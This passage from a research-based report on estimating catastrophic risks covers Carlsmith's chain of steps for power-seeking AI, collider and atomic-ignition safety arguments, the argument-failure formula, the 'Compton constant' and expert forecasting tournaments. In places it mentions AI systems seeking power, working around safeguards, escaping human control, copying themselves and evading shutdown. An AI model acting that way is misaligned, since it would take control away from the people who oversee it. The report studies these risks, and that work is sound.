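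The first two inputs draw on history, but the last two are judgements, and these two produce the whole 25-fold range. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the ends of ranges overstates uncertainty, since several inputs are rarely all extreme at once. This holds if the errors are independent, but someone too pessimistic about the third step is probably too pessimistic about the fourth as well. Beard and colleagues also criticize Hellman for openly selecting evidence to avoid seeming alarmist, which would make the estimate too low.

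The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a chain of six steps for the risk that AI systems will seek power against human wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's first version gave these probabilities:

- People can build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look useful: 40%.
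- Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has lost control: 40%.
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives about 5%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the argument into an interactive model, reports a median estimate of 9.15% among AI safety researchers who reviewed the argument. Their estimates varied enormously, and a few were reluctant to accept the six steps at all.

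Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the answer too low. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, so slightly underestimating every step produces a large underestimate overall. People may also forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If developers have already deployed dangerous systems despite the warnings, they are probably worse at containing them than one would have guessed beforehand. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so its product leaves out the probability of disaster by other routes.

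Averaging experts' estimates for each step before multiplying can also understate the overall risk. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps a 90% probability and another gives each step 10%. Their overall probabilities are 53% and one in a million, which average to 27%. Averaging each step first gives 50% per step and an overall probability of only 1.6%.

The bias can also go the other way. An author may leave out a necessary step, such as a failure to react to early warnings, or may find a detailed story more believable than its parts justify. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* quotes a typical sceptic who finds no specific flaw in such arguments but considers them "a bit conjunctive", and says that arguments of this kind are often wrong in unexpected ways. This is a reason to doubt the product, but it does not show whether to raise or lower it.

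### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues want AI developers to adopt probabilistic risk assessment, but with large changes. Engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, such as generators and breakers, but nobody can yet do this for a modern AI model. A model's behaviour also changes with new training and new uses, and it may fail in ways its designers never listed, including by working around its safeguards.

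In their version, assessors therefore start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and consider what harm each could lead to. They trace the steps from there to damage in society and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each step. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact figures. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

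Wide ranges avoid false precision, but they do not make the total more accurate. If the estimate for each of three steps spans a factor of ten, their product spans a factor of 1,000. The written assumptions may be more valuable than the total. The laboratory dispute could be untangled only because Fouchier had written down every factor.

### Pricing disasters as insurers price terrorism

A tree can include only failures that somebody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to imagine more of them before they happen. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly.

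*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the United States already does something similar for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and Carpenter and colleagues want a version for AI.

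The terrorism exercise estimates the loss if the attack happens but not the probability of the attack, and an expected loss requires both. Carpenter and colleagues hope that underwriting will calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but that would require probabilities, as *Dark Speculation* proposed. Insurers would struggle to supply them. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers lack the data on the frequency and severity of losses needed to price even present AI risks.

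Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster, unlike most terrorist attacks, might be global and trigger other disasters. But they argue that much of the damage, such as that from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, would resemble losses insurers already know how to estimate. That seems right for the cost of a given scenario, and governments could use such figures to plan a response. But the total risk also depends on scenarios nobody has written, and the terrorism programme has been adding only one scenario a year.

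## Safety calculations from physics, and the chance that they are wrong

Some disasters follow well-understood physical laws, so nobody has to imagine every way they could happen. Whether an asteroid hits the Earth depends on gravity and on the asteroid's position and speed. Astronomers can measure its position and speed repeatedly and correct their prediction long before the possible impact. For other physical calculations, the only full test is the dangerous event itself.

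### An asteroid that will miss

Astronomers using a survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to cause severe damage in one region. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 was 1.2%. The figures below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the *Final Notification* (2025) from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN).

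| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The 3.1% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was the highest NASA had recorded for an object of its size or larger. Yet ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and sudden fall in the odds as the usual pattern. Early measurements leave a large region of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. ESA (2025) explained, when the odds were at their highest, that Earth fills a growing share of that region as better measurements shrink it.

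As a simplified example, suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide and sits on the line, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.3%. If the line then shrinks until the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. The 3.1% was therefore not a mistake, since an asteroid with that chance of hitting should miss about 97 times in 100.

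An impact on the Moon in 2032 took longer to rule out. In spring 2025, when the asteroid became too faint for telescopes other than the James Webb Space Telescope, it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used Webb to find it again, half a standard deviation from its predicted position (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). They calculate that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and that it cannot hit the Earth in the next 100 years. NASA (2026) has also ruled out the lunar impact.

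### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project could not refine their answer in this way, because the first full test would be the explosion itself. According to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley Edward Teller raised the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb made the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world.

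Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, soon judged this "incredibly unlikely". Three of the project's scientists set out the calculation in detail in a 1946 report from Los Alamos. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region must produce more energy than it loses. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy through the transparent air. They compared the two rates and, wherever they were unsure, chose assumptions that overstated the danger. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists assumed that nuclei colliding with enough energy would always react.

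Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Even with a far larger bomb, the hot electrons would lose further energy through Compton scattering. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which calls a chain reaction in air "impossible". But in their closing lines, the scientists noted that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they called further work highly desirable.

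In a 1959 magazine feature, the novelist Pearl Buck attributed a famous figure to Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. The 1946 report compares energy gains and losses but gives no such probability. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says that Compton never saw the calculations. Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's.

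Time once reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that ignition of the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely", but in 1976 Bethe wrote: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the atmosphere. But experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible, so there is some probability that such a claim is mistaken.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

The same problem arose half a century later with particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert every atomic nucleus they touched into more of the same matter.

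The main argument that particle colliders are safe is that cosmic rays, many with far more energy than any collider can supply, have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits stationary matter, so anything it creates flies off at great speed and may do no harm. A head-on collision between two beams can leave slow debris, which would have more time to react with surrounding matter.

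A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. The rate at which astronomers see stars explode therefore limits how often collisions can produce strangelets like these. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

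Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it failed to account for a selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this after RHIC had been running for five years.

The safety argument about black holes changed more often, as Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that under certain assumptions the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction near Geneva, could make one. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, concluded that any such black hole would rapidly evaporate through Hawking radiation,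 a process that no experiment has confirmed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned that process, and CERN commissioned new work.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. Their argument has three layers:

- Several different physical theories imply that such tiny black holes would decay almost at once.
- If they did not decay, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays long ago, and it is still here.
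- If they could shed their charge, those made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, but dense stars would stop them. Either such black holes grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime, or they would have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

Each layer backs up the ones above it, so together they are much stronger than any one alone. But they are not fully independent, since the same people devised all three. Mangano and the other members of CERN's safety group worked at CERN, and the CERN theorist John Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson does not claim that the LHC is dangerous. The conclusion that it is safe survived each time an argument for it failed, which could be because it is true or because nobody was willing to give it up.

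### The argument-failure formula

Ord and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, A the claim that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A the claim that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The public needs to know P(X), the overall chance, which also includes the risk of catastrophe if the argument is wrong.

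In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

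The table applies the same two guesses to other reports.

| Chance according to the report | Chance after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly changes estimates of ordinary risks, but it sets a minimum for tiny ones. Once a reported risk is far below that minimum, lowering it further provides almost no extra reassurance. More reassurance comes from making the argument more reliable, or from finding separate reasons to think that the world would be safe even if the argument failed.

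### Errors in theory, model and calculation

To judge how reliable an argument is, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory (T) is the general science behind it, the model (M) applies that science to the case at hand, and the calculation (C) works out the answer. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

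This assumes that mistakes in the calculation are independent of the other two.

For 2024 YR4, the theory is gravity, the model specifies which bodies and forces matter, and the calculation fits an orbit to the observations. De Wit and colleagues checked one possible gap in the model, the slight push that an asteroid gets from giving off heat, and found that it would widen the uncertainty by only 5%. To guard against mistakes, three groups within the team measured the asteroid's position by different methods, and their results matched. The predicted miss distance is 22,900 km, with an error of 800 km. If the error is normally distributed, the chance of hitting the Moon is below 1 in 10^150. The chance that all three groups share some mistake must be larger than that, though still too small to worry about.

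Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, shows how a model can fail. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The same laboratory had produced the report on igniting the air, and its scientists knew the stakes were high in both cases.

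Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a theory failing. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the way it conducts heat, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion. He could not have allowed for heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. Calculations can also fail because of simple mistakes. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

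Ord and colleagues used error rates in other fields to estimate how often such errors occur. Biomedical journals had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000, but the rate estimated with a statistical model was between 0.1% and 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. They therefore consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation.

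These figures date from 2008 or earlier and come mostly from medicine, so they are a loose guide to physics. If every slip counts as a flaw, P(¬A) will be high, but P(X | ¬A) should then be low, because most slips are harmless. A rounding error, for example, seldom reverses a conclusion. Using a broad definition of a flaw for P(¬A) and a narrow one for P(X | ¬A) would exaggerate the risk.

The colliders' own history is more relevant. The 1999 assurance about black holes was mistaken, and so was part of the safety case for RHIC. Johnson adds that an LHC magnet unit blew apart during a test in 2007 because engineers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four design reviews had missed the error. These mistakes show that expert review of such machines misses serious errors far more often than once in a billion times, though none of them made a collider a danger to the world.

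### Objections to the formula

An estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower and a great deal of room for it to be higher, so doubts about the argument behind it tend to raise the risk. Doubts about a moderate estimate are as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. In the example above, if a flawed argument meant no risk, the total would fall only from 1 in a billion to 0.999 in a billion. Judd (2018) gives a separate reason to expect very low estimates to be too low, arguing in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* that imperfect models often understate the chance of improbable events.

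The objection is stronger when analysts have deliberately exaggerated the danger. If one of the pessimistic assumptions in the ignition report was wrong, the air was probably even safer than the report implied. Such assumptions lower P(X | ¬A), but they do not protect against an error nobody thought of, such as the reaction left out of the Castle Bravo yield calculation.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause such a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. A collider is different because physicists had described specific ways it might do harm. This reply seems right for pencils, but people still have to judge how plausible a mechanism must be before it counts,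 and they may disagree about speculative physics.

The most serious difficulty is that P(X | ¬A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit this and suggest working backwards from the risk that society would accept. Suppose it would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A) must be below

1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 0.00000015.

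If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X | ¬A), must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues consider it overconfident to assume a value that low without a substantial argument.

A defender of the LHC could argue that a flaw in the safety argument would not by itself create a dangerous black hole. The LHC would still have to be able to produce black holes, and they would have to survive, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. If someone gives that combination a chance of one in a million, the expected toll falls to 0.65 deaths, well within the limit. The verdict therefore depends on how likely these conditions seemed before anyone wrote the safety report, which the two sides would have to argue about because the formula can't settle it.

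Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

### From one in a trillion to the Compton constant

After correcting for selection effects, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk of a catastrophe from particle accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, or one in a trillion. Their bound depends on anthropic reasoning, a model of when planets formed and earlier work on the physics of collisions. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of these is seriously wrong, and that the yearly risk would then be one in a million. The total is

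10⁻¹² × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.000001 ≈ 10⁻⁹,

a thousand times the published limit. To keep the total below two in a trillion, the yearly risk if the argument failed would have to be no more than about one in a billion. Showing that would take another argument, which might also be wrong. A yearly risk of one in a billion may still be acceptable, but nobody should treat the original figure as accurate to within a factor of ten.

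An estimate of one in a trillion for extinction through nuclear war would deserve even less trust, because the behaviour of governments and the effects of a war on climate and harvests are much harder to model than the orbit of an asteroid. If the chance of a serious flaw were 10%, and the risk given a flaw were the same one in a million, the total risk would be one in ten million, 100,000 times the original estimate.

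In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI system would escape human control. It is named after Compton, although there is no evidence that his own number came from a calculation. The scientists at Los Alamos could compare energy gains with losses, but no theory of similar quality predicts what a highly capable AI system will do. A company's safety argument might therefore have, say, a 30% chance of being unsound. If the company reported a risk of one in a million, and the risk would be 1% if its argument failed, the total would be 0.3%, about 3,000 times the reported figure. The same doubt would affect a very high estimate less. If the company reported a risk of 90%, the total would still be at least 63%.

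## Forecasts and surveys of experts

When neither past events nor physical theory gives a usable probability for a disaster, researchers can ask people to estimate it. Hellman's chain for nuclear war and Carlsmith's for AI each depended on one person's judgement at several steps. A forecasting tournament collects many people's estimates for the same carefully defined events and scores them after each deadline passes.

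### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. The organizers used the usual threshold for a catastrophe, the death of 10% of the world's population, and required all the deaths to fall within five years. They counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

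The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organizers next merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total, and could win prizes for explanations that their teammates found useful.

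The table gives the final median forecasts. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the discussion below it, and Rodriguez and Harris's (2024) interview with the institute's research director, the economist Ezra Karger, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For single causes, the experts are specialists in that cause.

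| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about natural extinction, the only risk in the table with a long record, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Both groups put it at about 1 in 2 million a year, well below the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 inferred from how long humans have survived. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which suggests that their answers reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is as well as evidence about each hazard.

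The experts were also an unusual group, so the 6% figure is a poor guide to what specialists in general believe. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk a high priority. The organizers had recruited partly through organizations that work on such risks, and specialists who thought the subject far-fetched were unlikely to spend months on it. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

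### Estimates for pandemics

Williams reports the forecasts for disease in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The organizers feared that open discussion of the worst cases might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Just seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, so the expert medians could have changed substantially if one or two of them had changed their minds.

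| Event by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.63% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.85% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

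The superforecasters' median probability of 1% for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen is about 1 in 7,800 a year when spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. This matches the lowest of the four estimates from historical records, the highest of which was 1 in 1,200. Adding the medians for natural and engineered pathogens gives roughly 1 in 4,300 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,000 for the experts.

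Most teams began with the historical rate of epidemics that kill over 1% of humanity. They usually put it at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. The superforecasters' final figure was about a sixth of that. Forecasters mostly cited better medicine for going lower, but also noted that travel, ageing populations and changes in land use could raise the risk. Williams observes that they often listed such considerations without weighing them against each other.

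The superforecasters thought a natural epidemic ten times as deadly was 3.6 times less likely. If deaths follow a power law, that ratio implies a tail exponent of 0.56, close to the 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated from past epidemics. The experts' answers imply an exponent of nearly 1. The superforecasters apparently believed that medicine had made large epidemics much rarer without making the tail any thinner. However, these figures come from separate questions, and few forecasters probably compared their answers.

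Some answers are hard to reconcile. The median biorisk expert expected no biological attack with over 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as release by an AI system. Accidents and attacks after 2050 could also explain part of the gap. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 other specialists, whose median estimate for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, which would add up to about 8% by 2050. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

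### Months of argument and little agreement

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris 2023) reports that the organizers had expected debate to bring the two groups together. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points about halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger puts little weight on this convergence because news about AI during those months may have moved the experts. He recalls exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

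Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayesians, but makes more sense if people look for support for their existing beliefs when there is little risk of being shown to be wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

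Several participants blamed the format instead. They had argued through written comments with largely anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again with 22 people, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might settle the disagreement, but one of the best they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20.

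The two groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave only a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find, by 2030, AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to about 1%.

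### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
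|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts may have forecast AI progress better only because they expected faster technical change in general, so their record doesn't necessarily make them more trustworthy about AI risk. They did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 tonnes and the superforecasters 320,000.

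Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

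Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk. This weakens the main argument for preferring the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, since the superforecasters had qualified on questions that mostly resolved within two years. It does not show that skill is irrelevant to long-range forecasting. Morris notes that worried and unworried participants often gave similar answers to the short-range questions, so the results could show little difference in accuracy between the two groups. The next large batch of questions is due to resolve in 2030.

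### Percentages and odds

How a researcher asks for a probability can change the answer more than any argument in the tournament did. The tournament report also covers a survey of 912 college graduates, who gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI when asked for percentages. Both estimates fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

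The researchers then returned to the same pool of people and showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States. This time they asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Reduced by a factor of |
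|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, 2% means 166 million expected deaths among the people now alive, and 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300. The second method changed both the format and the examples, so the survey does not show which mattered more. The lower answers are also not necessarily more accurate. Karger describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely.

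Percentages have their own bias, because someone who thinks a risk is close to zero can err upwards by a long way but downwards hardly at all. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and gives it as one reason people overestimate rare events. Suppose 95 people in 100 give a risk as 0.01% and the other five carelessly write 10%. The average is 0.51%, about 50 times what nearly everyone believes. The median is still 0.01%, which is a good reason to report medians, but the median will also be biased if the question pushes most people in the same direction.

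The researchers had not run this test on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting on the results, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could change their estimates by a factor of hundreds. A factor of eight would be enough to turn the experts' 3% for extinction by AI into the superforecasters' 0.38%.

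According to Morris, people also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero in ordinary life, but overestimate them when asked to think about them. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can distinguish between such probabilities, using simulated worlds in which researchers know the true chances. It also planned to ask for comparisons with familiar risks, such as lightning, instead of bare numbers.

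### Scoring a tiny forecast

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by finding out who is most accurate, but accuracy is hard to measure when the events are rare. The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p, the average score will be

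p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when f equals p, so honest forecasts score best on average. But the penalty depends on the difference between f and p, not their ratio. When the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 0% therefore scores better on average than one of 25%, even though 0% would mean that a real danger is impossible.

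The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Forecasters also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero.

| Forecast when the true chance is 10% | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1000 | infinite |
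| 1% | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 25% | 0.1125 | 0.398 |

The logarithmic and Brier scores rank the forecasts of 1% and 25% in opposite order. For catastrophes the logarithmic score seems preferable, because confusing 1% with 0.01% is a serious mistake that worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0001. However, one surprise can dominate the logarithmic score. Suppose two people answer 1,000 independent questions about events that each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One gives the correct figure every time and the other always answers one in a million. The chance that none of the events happens is 37%, and in that case the second person scores better on both measures. If a single event happens, the second person's logarithmic penalty on that question is larger by 6.9, which outweighs the advantage gained on about 6,900 questions where nothing happens.

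By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 such questions to cut to 5% the chance that none of the events occurs and the record is misleading. The tournament had 172 questions across all subjects. Waiting for the main question to resolve would not help much either. Nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast of extinction, and survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.94, or 1.05 to 1.

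For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called ordinary tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts about existential risk. As a substitute, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. Their skill may reflect good judgement generally, but it could equally reflect a good sense of what the other participants thought, and most of those participants might have been wrong.

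### The 2026 expert panel and the AI forecasters

The institute now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer questions about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026 the organizers asked them about catastrophes on the same scale as in the tournament. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with the overall medians in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

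| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

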